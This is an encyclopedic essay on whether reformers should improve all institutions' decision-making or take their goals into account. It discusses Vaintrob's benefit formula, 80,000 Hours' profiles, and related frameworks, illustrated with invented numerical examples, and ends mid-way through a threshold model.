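# Value-neutral and value-aligned improvement of institutional decision-making

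## Two ways to improve how institutions decide

Improving institutional decision-making is a field of research and reform that tries to help governments, companies, charities and other organisations decide better. Its tools include training in forecasting, prediction markets (where people bet on future events and the price serves as a probability), methods for pooling expert opinion, voting reform and changes to how companies govern themselves. Much of the writing on it comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. People in the field agree that many powerful organisations reason badly, but disagree about whether reformers should help all of them reason well or should first consider each one's aims.

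Improving an institution's decisions can do harm if its goals are bad. A hypothetical secret police force, for example, has the job of finding and silencing a government's critics. Its analysts guess, its files are disorganized, and half its arrests are of the wrong people. The analysts then adopt the best available methods, attaching probabilities to their judgments, tracking how often they are right, and combining their estimates. The force makes fewer mistaken arrests, which benefits the people it would have wrongly picked up, but it also finds many more of the critics, and finds them sooner. It now decides far better by its own standards, and the country is a worse place to live in. Effective Thesis makes the general point in *Improving Institutional Decision-making*, which treats technical competence and altruistic motivation as separate, so an institution may have only the competence.

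Some reformers accept that such cases exist but still want better reasoning everywhere, because they expect the gains elsewhere to be larger. Others would choose which institutions to help based on their goals, or try to improve those goals.

### What the terms mean

"Institution" here means a formally organised group of people, usually with a legal identity, such as a ministry, a company or a charity. This definition comes from *Which Institutions?* (Effective Institutions Project, 2021), a framework for choosing which organisations to work on, and it excludes looser groups such as "the media" and "the public". The framework defines "decision-making" very broadly, as everything within an institution's control that leads up to its actions, from settling its basic purpose to running a programme day to day. Improving decision-making in this sense can therefore mean working on an institution's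 goals, on its skill in reaching them, or on both, and this ambiguity is the source of some of the confusion in the field.

Decision quality is a narrower concept: how well an institution's decisions serve its own goals, whatever these are. The Effective Institutions Project prefers to judge it by the process rather than the results, since results also depend on luck. Its version, adapted from a scheme that the consultancy Strategic Decisions Group developed with the decision analyst Ronald Howard in the 1980s, has four parts: agreement between the goals an institution states and those its conduct reveals, attention in proportion to the stakes, a good range of options, and accurate judgments and predictions. Lizka Vaintrob's 2021 essay *Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"*, which framed the present question, describes decision quality more simply, as a measure of how well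 an institution can use its resources for its aims. She includes staff incentives in this measure. For example, a manager who hides a failing project to protect his career lowers decision quality, because the institution continues to act on false information. Vaintrob knowingly combines many separate abilities on this one scale.

Value alignment is the degree to which the goals an institution pursues in practice agree with general wellbeing. It can be negative, as it is for the secret police. On Vaintrob's account, an institution with purely private aims can be well aligned if those aims happen to suit the public. Alignment also depends on what counts as wellbeing. The Effective Institutions Project built its framework to work with more than one measure and tried two: the number of years people live, weighted by how well those years go, and the reduction of existential risk (the risk of events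 that would permanently and drastically cut the value of the future). A company whose products make life easier today while its laboratories develop something dangerous could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Only the goal an institution pursues in practice counts towards value alignment. Suppose a health insurer's charter commits it to keeping customers healthy, but its managers earn bonuses for refusing valid claims. Its value alignment depends on the goal revealed by those refusals, rather than the one stated in its charter. The Effective Institutions Project recommends a similar approach where disregard for a mission is entrenched in an institution's culture, as in an agency that cares more about keeping power than about the people it serves.

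Making the insurer live up to its charter would count as a gain in decision quality on the Project's four-part list, which includes agreement between stated and revealed goals. On the definitions here it is a change of goals, because the aim the insurer actually pursues moves closer to wellbeing. In the reverse case, an agency with a cruel charter and quietly lenient staff would do more harm if it followed its charter more faithfully. It would be odd to call that an improvement of any kind, and under these definitions it isn't one. The manager who hides his failing project is a different case, because the institution as a whole gains nothing by it and would stop him if it knew.

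Value-neutral improvement raises decision quality without selecting institutions by their goals or trying to change those goals. Research on prediction markets is an example, since any government or company can use the results. Vaintrob's other example is the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, a system in which voters may mark as many candidates as they like. The Center tries to improve how votes turn into results without changing voters' values.

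Value-aligned improvement, which Vaintrob calls "value-oriented", takes institutions' goals into account. One form is targeted improvement, which raises decision quality only at institutions whose goals are already beneficial, for example by teaching forecasting only to disaster-relief agencies. Choosing an institution for its size or influence is not targeting in this sense, because harmful institutions, such as a secret police force, can also be large or influential. The other form is goal change, which brings an institution's goals closer to general wellbeing, for example by requiring a government to weigh the interests of people not yet born.

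### How the distinction arose

Jess Whittlestone's September 2017 profile for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that benefit the world, became the standard statement of the field within effective altruism. She argued that better decisions in important institutions could help with almost every other problem. 80,000 Hours announced the profile a few weeks later in *New problem profile* (2017), which opens with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Intelligence agencies had called it "highly probable" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Policymakers took this to mean near-certainty, though it could as easily have meant 70 or 80 per cent. The announcement also mentions a rival account, in which the government had already decided to invade and the intelligence followed the decision. If that account is right, clearer probabilities would have changed little.

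Ian David Moss, a consultant to foundations and public agencies, started a Facebook group on the topic in 2018, and a first meeting took place in London in 2019. On 28 December 2020 Moss, Vicky Clayton and Laura Green, in *Improving Institutional Decision-Making*, announced a volunteer working group to help coordinate the field. Their working definition of the field combined raising the technical quality of the world's most important decisions with bringing those decisions closer to the values of effective altruism. The group then asked 74 people what the field should cover. By the time it reported the answers, in *Refining improving institutional decision-making as a cause area*, it had become the Effective Institutions Project. Of the 43 people who commented on the definition, a large majority disliked the part about values, most often because it might put outsiders off. Several wanted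 such work to serve each institution's own preferences instead.

Vaintrob encountered this disagreement in the summer of 2021 as an intern at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. She was finishing a project on prediction markets, wanted a framework for estimating how much good they do, and found that people were using one name for two rather different activities. The Effective Institutions Project had come close to the same distinction a month earlier. *Which Institutions?* says that an institution can produce better outcomes by adopting more altruistic goals or by pursuing its existing goals more reliably, and warns that the second route can benefit the institution while harming the world. Vaintrob named the two approaches and argued for the value-oriented one because better reasoning also strengthens harmful institutions. She told readers that she had never done serious work in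 the area and had probably misunderstood parts of it.

She placed 80,000 Hours' profile, as it stood on 12 September 2021, on the value-neutral side because it did not mention changing any institution's aims. Although it singled out "key institutions", it did so because of their influence. The current version, *Improving decision making in key institutions*, which adapts Whittlestone's text, is harder to classify because it covers both neutral tools, such as forecasting and prediction markets, and measures that aim at particular goals, such as the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales and company structures meant to stop profit from overriding a mission. It recommends Vaintrob's essay. Its list of objections includes uncertainty about the best interventions, the appeal of working on a problem directly, the difficulty of getting institutions to change, and the possibility that better information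 would do more, but it omits the danger of making a harmful institution more effective.

### Vaintrob's formula and diagram

Vaintrob proposes that the good an institution does is, very roughly, a product:

benefit = value alignment × decision quality × other factors

The other factors include the scope of the institution's power, which she sets aside for simplicity. Because the formula is a product, skill has no worth of its own and only enlarges the effects of the institution's goals, good or bad. Good goals also achieve nothing without the ability to act on them. If the formula were a sum, skill would count as good in any institution and could partly make up for bad goals.

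She draws the formula as a graph, with decision quality on the horizontal axis and value alignment on the vertical axis. Each institution is a point, and its benefit is the area of the rectangle with opposite corners at the origin and that point, counted as negative below the horizontal axis. Institution A has good goals but decides badly, so its point is high up and close to the vertical axis. Its rectangle is tall and thin, so a small improvement in decision quality adds a lot of benefit. Institutions C and D have goals that agree poorly with public wellbeing. Her example is an institution whose only goal is to open giant factory farms. Improving such an institution's decisions adds no benefit or does harm.

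Each kind of reform moves points on this graph in a different direction. Value-neutral improvement moves points to the right, wherever they lie. Targeted improvement does the same only for points already well above the axis, and goal change moves points upwards. Vaintrob also allows for diagonal moves, in which a broad reform raises both quality and alignment, but alignment has to rise enough relative to quality. If the secret police have an alignment of −0.7 and a quality of 0.5, both invented figures, their benefit is −0.35. If their quality rises to 0.6, their alignment must rise to about −0.58 to keep the harm from growing. A reform that made the force much more effective but only slightly better aligned could therefore leave the country worse off.

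Institutions in the left half of the graph, where decision quality is negative, defeat their own purposes. Vaintrob imagines an incompetent animal-welfare group that turns the public against animal welfare. If the group shifted its focus to farmed animals, its goals would arguably improve, but the outcome would be worse because turning the public against that cause does more harm. Similarly, a malicious institution that defeats its own purposes does some good. Vaintrob guesses that self-defeating groups are rare, small, or short-lived. She also takes the odd result as a sign of a problem with her definition of alignment, since effective altruists count effectiveness among their values.

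### Adding power and many institutions

The formula describes one institution at a time, whereas a reformer who publishes a better forecasting method may affect thousands. The extension that follows is this text's own, not Vaintrob's. Take power out of the "other factors" and call it *p*, write *v* for value alignment and *q* for decision quality, and add up over all institutions:

total benefit = Σ *p·v·q*

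Suppose a reform raises decision quality by the same amount, Δ*q*, everywhere. The total then changes by

Δ*q* × Σ *p·v*

Since Δ*q* is positive, the reform helps only if the sum of *p·v* is positive, meaning that the average alignment of institutions, weighted by their power, is above zero. This condition does not depend on the present level of *q*. On this model, evidence that institutions reason badly therefore shows that there is room for improvement, but not that an equal improvement everywhere would do good.

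Four institutions with invented numbers illustrate how this works. Power is in arbitrary units, and alignment runs from −1 to +1. The last three columns give the change in total benefit for each unit of quality that the other institutions gain.

| Institution | Power *p* | Alignment *v* | All gain equally | Police gain twice as much | Police gain nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | 3 | +0.6 | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
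| Aid agency | 1 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Retailer | 2 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Secret police | 4 | −0.7 | −2.8 | −5.6 | 0 |
| Sum | 10 | | **+0.1** | **−2.7** | **+2.9** |

Three of the four institutions are benign, and the unweighted average alignment of all four is +0.225. But improving them equally yields only +0.1, because the police hold four-tenths of the power. If the police scored only slightly lower, at −0.75 instead of −0.7, the sum would be −0.1 and the same reform would do harm.

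Who gains most matters more than the average gain. If the police gain twice as much quality as everyone else, perhaps because they have money for training and are keen to have better predictions, the sum drops to −2.7. If they gain none, it rises to +2.9. The reform as a whole does harm once the police gain only about 4 per cent more than the others.

Changing an institution's goals affects the other factor, alignment. Suppose each institution starts with a decision quality of 0.5. Raising the alignment of the police by 0.1 adds 4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.2, to the total, while raising everyone's decision quality by 0.1 adds 0.01. But the comparison ignores how much money and effort each change would take, and softening the aims of a secret police force may be close to impossible from outside. Vaintrob acknowledges that shifting institutions' goals could be very difficult in general.

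The example gives one institution far more weight than the others, and there is some reason to think that real institutions are similarly unequal. In *A landscape analysis of institutional improvement*, the Effective Institutions Project estimated what a large, well-designed investment could achieve at 41 powerful organisations. Ten of them accounted for more than 70 per cent of the total opportunity to reduce existential risk. Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, DeepMind, the US National Security Council and the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party ranked near the top. The Project calls these figures rough guidance, and they measure opportunity, which is not quite the same as power. But if influence is nearly that concentrated, the sign of Σ *p·v* depends on a handful of institutions, so counting how many of the world's organisations mean well is a poor way to estimate that sign.

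### What the formula assumes

The formula makes four assumptions, and these are the points in dispute between the two approaches.

The calculations above raise *q* while holding *v* fixed, so they assume that better reasoning doesn't change an institution's goals. Vaintrob finds no clear argument that it would, and points to the orthogonality thesis from the theory of artificial intelligence, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If careful reasoning does tend to make institutions more humane, value-neutral improvement also improves their goals, and the calculations understate its benefits. If greater competence instead makes institutions more ambitious, the calculations overstate those benefits.

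Using the formula as a guide also requires knowing at least the sign of the weighted average. Vaintrob's best guess is that institutions are at least slightly beneficial on average, but she adds that a few might do an overwhelming amount of harm, and she had seen no analysis that ruled this out. Part of the difficulty is classifying disasters. A war counts as poor decision quality if a well-meaning government blundered into it but as negative alignment if the government wanted it all along, and the two accounts of Iraq differ on which of these applies to the invasion.

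The best result in the table, +2.9, depends on the police getting none of the benefits. A consultant inside a health ministry has some control over who learns a method, but a researcher who publishes one has almost no control, because the police can read it too.

Finally, the sum treats each institution's effect on the world as independent of what the others do. This assumption is tolerable for a retailer and an aid agency, but much less so for two rival states, because better judgment in one government can change what the other fears and how it acts.

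## The case for improving reasoning everywhere

Supporters of value-neutral improvement can accept that better methods would make a secret police force more dangerous. They argue that the gains at other institutions outweigh this harm, or that reformers who tried to choose which institutions to help would do worse. Several arguments with different premises support this position, so refuting one doesn't necessarily refute the others.

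### Benign aims and costly mistakes

People usually set up an institution to benefit somebody. A hospital serves its patients and a company its owners and customers, and hardly anyone founds an organisation to hurt people. Vaintrob, who ends up doubting the neutral approach, finds this plausible, and adds that many institutions probably increase economic growth while pursuing private aims. If most institutions are like this, helping all of them reason better may do good on balance. The argument works only if the benefits to an institution's members and customers usually exceed the harm to everyone else, and the exceptions are not powerful enough to outweigh the rest.

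Zershaaneh Qureshi makes a similar assumption in 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025), a profile about AI tools that could help governments and other groups think and cooperate. Qureshi guesses that actors with truly malicious intentions are uncommon. That may be right, but value alignment depends on the effects of an institution's goals, whatever the motives behind them. The owners of a factory farm can harm animals without wishing them ill. The case for value-neutral improvement requires harmful goals to be rare or weak, which is a stronger claim than that malice is rare.

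Another argument is that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding a situation, failing to foresee the consequences, or missing a settlement that would have been better for everyone. Qureshi's examples are institutions that ignored climate scientists for decades, responded badly to early warnings about COVID-19, and rushed into wars that all parties later regretted. Better methods could reduce all three failures without changing what anyone wants. In its older profile on institutions, 80,000 Hours asks whether better emergency procedures would have helped the United States during the pandemic, when it went without reliable rapid tests for much longer than similar countries.

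On war, Qureshi cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often fight because they have difficulty sharing information or making reliable commitments. In an invented example of the information problem, two governments dispute a province worth 100 units to either, and each would lose 20 units in a war even if it won. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, and any division that gives each more than 30 is better for both than war. If each instead thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each expects 80 − 20 = 60, and no division of 100 can give both 60. An accurate forecast that both governments trusted would make a peaceful division possible again, even if neither became kinder.

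This argument depends on most harm resulting from error, and its supporters sometimes count too much as error. Qureshi also attributes river pollution by companies to failures of fact-checking, prediction or negotiation. But a company may know exactly what it discharges and profit from doing so. Better negotiation might let the people downstream strike a deal with the company, though better reasoning inside it would not help them. Even for a single event such as the invasion of Iraq, people dispute how much was error and how much was intent.

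### Preparing for problems nobody has foreseen

Another advantage of general methods is that reformers need not know in advance which problems the methods will solve. The philosopher Nick Beckstead explored this idea in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), and in a talk that year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*. A broad attempt strengthens humanity's ability to deal with many possible challenges, while a targeted one prepares for a particular challenge. Beckstead's "targeted" refers to problems, not to institutions' goals, so the word "narrow" is clearer, as in the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*. A forecasting course solely on pandemics, open to every health ministry in the world, would be narrow but still value-neutral.

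Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel featuring a telephone and wants future people to have good long-distance communication. Designing telephones would be pointless, because he knows almost nothing about how one might work. He would do better to become a teacher or to oppose political and religious threats to science, which would help later generations invent the telephone themselves. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (Tomasik 2013) makes the same point about an altruist in 1800, who would have lacked most of modern economics, biology and probability theory. If he had chosen a specific cause for its importance centuries later, he would almost certainly have chosen the wrong one, but he might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection, cooperative institutions and wisdom would matter. In a harsher version by the writer Gwern Branwen, an Englishman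 of 1500 worries about the end of humanity and spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse.

All these examples depend on the assumptions that specific problems are hard to predict, that general capacity passes down to the people who will face them, and that those people will use it for ends we would approve of. Brian Tomasik, who writes from the standpoint of reducing suffering, makes the last assumption explicit. He thinks the main danger of leaving hard questions to future people is that they may not care about what we care about, so he prefers the slogan "more wisdom" to "more intelligence". His version of the argument is only partly value-neutral, since he calls for ethical reflection as well as skill.

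Beckstead and Shulman (2013), in *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy*, apply the broad approach to philanthropy. They contrast preparing for specific dangers, such as engineered diseases, with raising general capacities through economic growth, education, political coordination and better use of information. Improved forecasting is one of the five causes they would investigate first. They especially value good forecasts and getting scientific knowledge to policymakers, because these help disproportionately with global challenges. They think policymakers' understanding of current science matters more, relative to the speed of scientific progress, in a long-run analysis than in a short-term one.

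The philosopher Toby Ord disagrees with the historical comparison. Most of the existential risk we face now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so a narrow effort can accomplish far more today than it could have in 1500. Ord adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than narrow work. This second point applies less to the tools discussed here. 80,000 Hours guesses that only about 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the kinds of decision-making reform it finds most exciting, although many more researchers and consultants work on decision making in general.

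Beckstead moved some way towards Ord's position. By 2017, when he was choosing grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, he had become less sceptical of narrow work, as Robert Wiblin reports in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017). He told Wiblin that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting was "plausibly good", but he found the case for preventing global catastrophes more straightforward. His list of what might lead to wiser choices at critical moments included individual judgment, collective judgment and the values of the people choosing.

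### Public knowledge as a check on institutions

Better methods may also help the people an institution affects. Suppose a ministry claims that a new sentencing law will cut reoffending by 20 per cent, while a public forecasting site with a good record predicts a fall of 2 per cent. Journalists and opposition politicians can ask the ministry to explain the difference, and voters can remember the answer. The site's founders do not need to take a view of the ministry's aims. In similar examples from Vaintrob, a government removes redundant bureaucracy, which makes its decisions easier for voters to understand, or several technology companies start publishing reviews of their past decisions, which puts pressure on others to do the same.

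80,000 Hours hopes that large prediction markets could one day give an authoritative shared picture of what people know on many topics. It concedes that many topics do not yet have large markets, and that a price can move without anyone knowing why.

This argument works only if the information is public and outsiders can act on it, as they can in some countries through elections, courts and a free press. A secret police force would read public forecasts and keep its own secret. The argument therefore supports open forecasting sites much more strongly than private training for officials. Vaintrob thinks improving a society's intellectual climate is too vague a goal to be a main reason for the field, though she holds this view weakly and agrees that more clarity seems good. She compares it to basic research in physics or mathematics, which effective altruists tend to support only when they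 see a clear use for it.

### Doubts about the reformers' own judgment

A reformer who selects institutions by their goals has to judge which goals are good, which goals an institution really pursues, and what will happen if it grows stronger, and each judgment is easy to get wrong. Vaintrob notes that better decisions could help one government dominate another economically or militarily. The effect on the world would probably be enormous, but she thinks it is so hard to predict that an estimate could be wrong even about whether the effect would be good or bad. Reformers who doubt that they can choose the right institutions to strengthen have some reason to offer the same help to all of them.

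Tomasik makes a related argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). Differential intellectual progress, a term he takes from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, means prioritizing ideas that reduce risk over ideas that increase it. Tomasik argues that a slower, more deliberative and clearer-headed world improves the prospects of nearly every set of values, so people who disagree about ethics can all support it. He wants this change to reach all parties. If most of society stopped to think while the people pursuing fast technological breakthroughs did not slow down, careful people would be less likely to make those breakthroughs first, and the outcome could be worse than before. This is a reason to worry about improving only well-intentioned institutions, at least when the improvement makes them more cautious.

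Tomasik is much less confident about forecasting. He lists proposals from Carl Shulman, Beckstead's co-author, for forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and "science courts", but objects that these would indirectly speed up technology. He asks whether they could accelerate arms races if armed forces used them, and doubts that they encourage compassion as much as philosophy does.

Improving everyone's abilities does not always leave everyone better off. Tomasik imagines two Stone Age tribes, one of which wants to leave the land untouched while the other wants to develop it. As long as neither tribe knows how to develop the land, the first gets its way by default. Teaching both tribes equally, or even teaching the first more, could let the second succeed. But he argues that wiser tribes would also be better at compromise, and might agree on modest development with protected areas instead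 of going to war.

His other example is shelters that would help civilisation recover after a near-extinction catastrophe. Many altruists want them because they hope humanity will settle space. Tomasik probably opposes them because he expects settling space to spread suffering. If the work done on shelters depends on the number of supporters minus opponents, education that multiplies both groups by 100 turns a margin of 10 − 1 = 9 into one of 1,000 − 100 = 900. The opponents are still one in eleven, but they lose by a much larger margin. Similarly, in Vaintrob's formula, multiplying every institution's decision quality by the same factor multiplies the total benefit by that factor, whether the total is positive or negative. That sign depends on whose account of wellbeing is used in the alignment scores. Uncertainty about values weakens the case for choosing among institutions, but it also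 makes us less able to know that helping all of them does good.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends

In its profile on decision making, 80,000 Hours says improving decisions in key institutions could be among the most important problems to work on. It is less sure of this than of its recommendations in other areas, because the people it consulted disagree about what to do. 80,000 Hours updated the text in March 2023 and has since added links to newer material.

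It recommends testing existing techniques more rigorously, inventing new ones, getting important institutions to adopt the best of them, and increasing funding for all three. Existing techniques need much more testing. Calibration training, which teaches people to attach realistic probabilities to their beliefs, has reasonable evidence behind it, but most of the training uses trivia questions. Few researchers have run controlled tests of the structured techniques that intelligence analysts use, such as listing and checking their key assumptions. Forecasting has made the most progress on well-defined questions about the near future, and 80,000 Hours admits that nobody knows how much better forecasts improve decisions inside large organisations.

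For people who want to spread good methods, the profile suggests "any major government", and perhaps especially its offices for intelligence, national security and foreign policy, technology policy, overseas development and defence. It names the US Department of Defense and the British Ministry of Defence. It also suggests large funders such as the Gates Foundation, international organisations such as the United Nations, companies that build transformative technologies, and the agencies that regulate those companies. Finally, it recommends becoming a programme manager at IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, which it describes as probably the largest funder of research in the area. IARPA ran the forecasting tournament that Tetlock's team won.

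80,000 Hours selects these bodies because they control large resources or work on important problems, and does not test their aims. All the government departments it names are British or American, which may reflect an unstated judgment about whose goals are acceptable, or just where its readers live. Its list of major objections omits harmful actors, which matters most for the military and intelligence bodies. Good forecasting may help an army avoid a war its government would regret, but may also help it win a war it should never have started. 80,000 Hours comes closest to this problem when it says it takes seriously the worry that OpenAI could set off an arms race. Its profile links to Vaintrob's essay but does not answer her objection.

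Qureshi's later profile does address it, and proposes speeding up the development of two kinds of AI tool. Epistemic tools, such as automated fact-checkers and forecasting systems, help people work out what is true or likely. Coordination tools help groups with competing interests reach agreements and check that everyone keeps them. Qureshi expects advanced AI to force institutions to make harder decisions in less time, so a good verification system could be much more useful if it arrived a few months earlier. The profile suggests that a few hundred more people should work on this. 80,000 Hours included "AI-enhanced decision making" among its emerging priorities in August 2026.

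One objection Qureshi discusses is that companies may build the tools anyway to make money. Qureshi replies that even a small speed-up could matter, and that some tools, such as aids to ethical reasoning, have little commercial appeal. Another objection is that the work could bring dangerous AI sooner, for instance because a system that forecasts well may also plan well. Qureshi answers that the extra investment would be tiny compared with the billions already going into AI, and advises people to prefer safer products such as fact-checkers.

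The remaining objection is that the tools could be misused. A group with better forecasting or negotiating tools could gain an illegitimate advantage or, in an extreme case, seize power. Qureshi still expects the tools to prevent more harm than they enable, assuming that malice is rare and most harm is done by mistake. In notes to the profile, 80,000 Hours adds the engineer Eric Drexler's argument that the prospect of great abundance could make rivals more willing to cooperate. The notes also include a warning from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that a step towards more coordination can do harm when only some people take it. For this reason, Qureshi wants wide access to the tools, since the most powerful actors will otherwise have the best ones. Qureshi also wants developers to consider whether each tool favours harmful uses, which is a retreat from strict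 neutrality. The profile thanks Vaintrob, among others, for help.

### Vaintrob's four defences and Moss's reply

In her 2021 essay, Vaintrob identified four ways that value-neutral work might turn out well. She was open to all of them but found none convincing.

The average institution may already have good aims. Exceptions that have raised concern include industrial farming and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. But if the typical institution's aims are roughly neutral, improving reasoning everywhere achieves little.

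Better decision-making might improve an institution's goals as a side effect. Vaintrob's evidence is a framework by Marie Buhl and Tom Barnes for judging reforms to democracy by their long-term effects. They scored features of democracy out of 10 for how far reformers should maximise them. "Accuracy", meaning how faithfully the choice of representatives reflects what voters want, scored 8, largely because it seems to lower the risks of authoritarianism and great-power war. "Voter competence" scored 10 and "responsiveness" 6. These scores are two people's judgments about democracies. They suggest that a neutral reform can have good results, but they don't show that it changes anyone's goals. Vaintrob adds that if voters would choose a vast expansion of factory farming, turning their wishes into policy more accurately would make things worse.

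Neutral work might also produce basic tools that benefit society as a whole. She finds this intuitive, but wants a more careful analysis before relying on it.

Finally, well-meaning institutions might adopt new tools sooner than harmful ones. Vaintrob finds this implausible because she knows of efficient, technologically advanced institutions that seem very harmful and benign ones that are slow to change. Unless reformers intervene, she would assume that adoption is unrelated to an institution's goals. Ian David Moss, commenting on the essay, thought she had dismissed this defence too quickly. He argued that professional networks are so separate that a tool open to everyone may reach mostly well-intentioned people, and he believed this was happening with the forecasting site Metaculus. She called this a really good point. One example from an insider is weak evidence, but it shows why adoption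 might depend on an institution's goals.

Moss also questioned whether the neutral view had any real supporters, writing that it was not "really much of a thing" in effective altruism. People there disagreed about whether to try to change organisations' values, he wrote, but agreed that those values mattered. Vaintrob had given the Center for Election Science as an example of neutral work, but Moss thought it an awkward case because democracy rests on the idea that no citizen's preferences should count for more than another's. Vaintrob largely agreed with him. She conceded that 80,000 Hours implicitly favoured a targeted approach, since it encouraged people to take good methods to high-impact institutions. She probably conceded too much, because choosing institutions by their impact is different from choosing them by their goals. She still defended her voting example, since voters may be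 nationalistic or give too little weight to animals and future people.

She also replied that some popular projects on rationality and decision-making paid little attention to institutions' values. Moss then marked part of his original comment as no longer his view. He explained that he had written it before he fully understood that she counted general-purpose tools as value-neutral. The science of forecasting qualified, and effective altruists had put real effort into it, so he called his remark "unfair". Few people seem to have defended indifference to goals as a principle, apart from several respondents to his own group's survey. The neutral approach is more often a result of the kind of work being done, since someone can develop a better way to combine forecasts without asking who will use it.

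## The case for taking goals into account

Vaintrob wants anyone who proposes a project to improve institutional decision-making to show that it either helps only institutions whose goals are already good or improves institutions' goals as well as their decisions.

### Selecting institutions, or improving goals and skill together

Selection is the simpler of Vaintrob's two options. Her examples include research on how to make academia work better and some work with governments. Selection can also influence which institutions survive. She imagines three companies competing to sell alternatives to meat, one of which uses a process that harms animals or the environment. Helping the other two make better decisions might let them win the market. She expects a trade-off between the size of an effect and how predictable it is. A reformer can probably tell which of three food companies is the best,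 but that choice matters far less to the world than a choice between rival governments.

In his comments on her essay, Moss added that an institution with bad goals may have more options because it is less constrained by ethics, which could give it an advantage in gaining power. For example, a food company willing to lie about its ingredients has that option in addition to all the options of an honest competitor. If Moss is right, helping both companies equally would still leave the honest one at a disadvantage, which is a reason to help it more.

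If effective altruists strictly select institutions by their goals, they will mainly help their own organisations, whose goals they trust most. Vaintrob counts this as targeted improvement but tentatively suggests giving it a separate name. Otherwise, a programme for improving the world's institutions could end up mainly giving management advice to a small group of sympathetic charities.

Vaintrob's other option is for methods that anyone can use. Her examples are research on systems of cooperation, broad advocacy for rationality and evidence-based decisions, and theoretical work on making charities more effective. The charity research fits well, because most of the people who read it run charities. It is less clear why general advocacy for rationality should improve anyone's goals. Vaintrob doesn't explain this, so by her own standard, its supporters still need to give an argument.

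She does not recommend working on goals alone, because goals are hard to change and many institutions may already have good enough goals but lack the ability to achieve them. She also points out that a field devoted only to better values would be hard to distinguish from moral advocacy, which effective altruists already pursue under other names.

### Benevolence, intelligence and power

Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain set out a more detailed version of the same idea in *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (2020), a year before Vaintrob's essay. They judge changes by their effect on the long-term future, and their framework applies to any actor, from one person to humanity as a whole.

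Benevolence is how well an actor's moral beliefs or values fit the aim of making the future better. Someone who cares equally about everyone, wherever and whenever they live, ranks near the top, a typical person in the middle, and dictators and sadists at the bottom. Intelligence covers the intellectual abilities and factual beliefs that help an actor make and carry out plans that serve its values, including forecasting, knowledge of the world and skill at coordinating with others. Power covers everything else that helps carry out plans, such as money, political office, charisma and physical force.

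Concrete plans don't count towards benevolence. Suppose two people sincerely want to help future generations, and one works to reduce existential risk while the other campaigns against nuclear power. Aird and Shovelain assume for the example that the campaign does harm, but they would still call the two people equally benevolent. They attribute the campaigner's worse plan to lower intelligence, in their sense of the word, perhaps because she has received misleading information.

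The definition is harder to apply to organisations. A company's main goal may not be the main goal of any of its directors, employees or owners, so averaging their values would give the wrong answer. A reader, Edo Arad, suggested counting incentives as part of benevolence, since in large organisations they may matter more than morality. Aird agreed, but admitted that incentives did not fit neatly into a definition about moral beliefs. Value alignment is easier to apply here because it already includes goals that come from an institution's pay scheme.

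The framework has nine implications, most of which follow from the idea that each factor matters more when the others are high. Making an actor more benevolent is nearly always good, and does more good if the actor is a senior civil servant or a millionaire than if the actor has little influence. Making an actor more intelligent is good only if the actor's benevolence is above a certain level, called the benevolence threshold. Below that threshold, the actor becomes better at pursuing bad goals, and the harm grows with the actor's power. Making an actor more powerful is good only if the actor has enough of both benevolence and intelligence.

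Increasing an actor's intelligence is safer than increasing their power because intelligence can change which plan they choose. Aird and Shovelain imagine the leader of a group on an island who wants to take everyone to a forest but has mistaken the location of a lava pit for the forest's. A better map would save the group. Extra food, stamina and charisma would only help the leader get everyone to the lava sooner. Aird and Shovelain also describe a policymaker who wants to benefit every country and generation but thinks this requires the fastest possible technological progress. If that belief is mistaken, promoting the policymaker makes things worse, while good arguments about the risks of new technology might change the policymaker's plan.

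An institution can sometimes use its power to become more intelligent, as when a foundation hires more researchers to check its grants. The factors can also change together. In the discussion of Vaintrob's essay, Moss gives the example of a charity that widens its mission to cover more countries. Its goals improve, but it may also gain access to new funders and so become more powerful.

Aird and Shovelain rank the three kinds of change by how reliably they do good, with benevolence first, then intelligence, then power. The ranking rests on the large assumption that all three are equally easy to bring about. When a reader suggested that benevolence might be the hardest to increase, Aird replied that each factor has many parts and that some would be easier to increase than others. He expected it to be easier to teach someone facts about existential risks than to improve their critical thinking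 in general.

The claim that more benevolence almost never does harm also conflicts with their own example. If the campaigner had cared only about herself, she might have stayed at home. She campaigned because she cared about future generations, and they assume that the campaign does harm. For misguided actors, then, it may be better to correct the plan before strengthening the motive.

### Why the threshold depends on the kind of knowledge

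Aird and Shovelain don't say where the benevolence threshold lies, but they think it differs between kinds of knowledge. An authoritarian government or an army might be selfish without being sadistic. Teaching it biotechnology could be dangerous, because it might use the knowledge to make weapons. It could be safe to teach it global priorities research, which compares the world's problems to find where effort would do the most good, because a selfish government would have little use for that research and a slightly altruistic one might act on it.

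A simple model with invented numbers, which is not in their essay, makes this more precise. Suppose an actor devotes a share *b* of its effort to beneficial ends and the rest to harmful ones. A piece of knowledge would add *g* units of good if the actor used it only for beneficial ends, and *h* units of harm if it used it only for harmful ones. Then

net benefit = *b·g* − (1 − *b*)·*h*

which is positive only when *b* is greater than *h* / (*g* + *h*). That fraction is the threshold.

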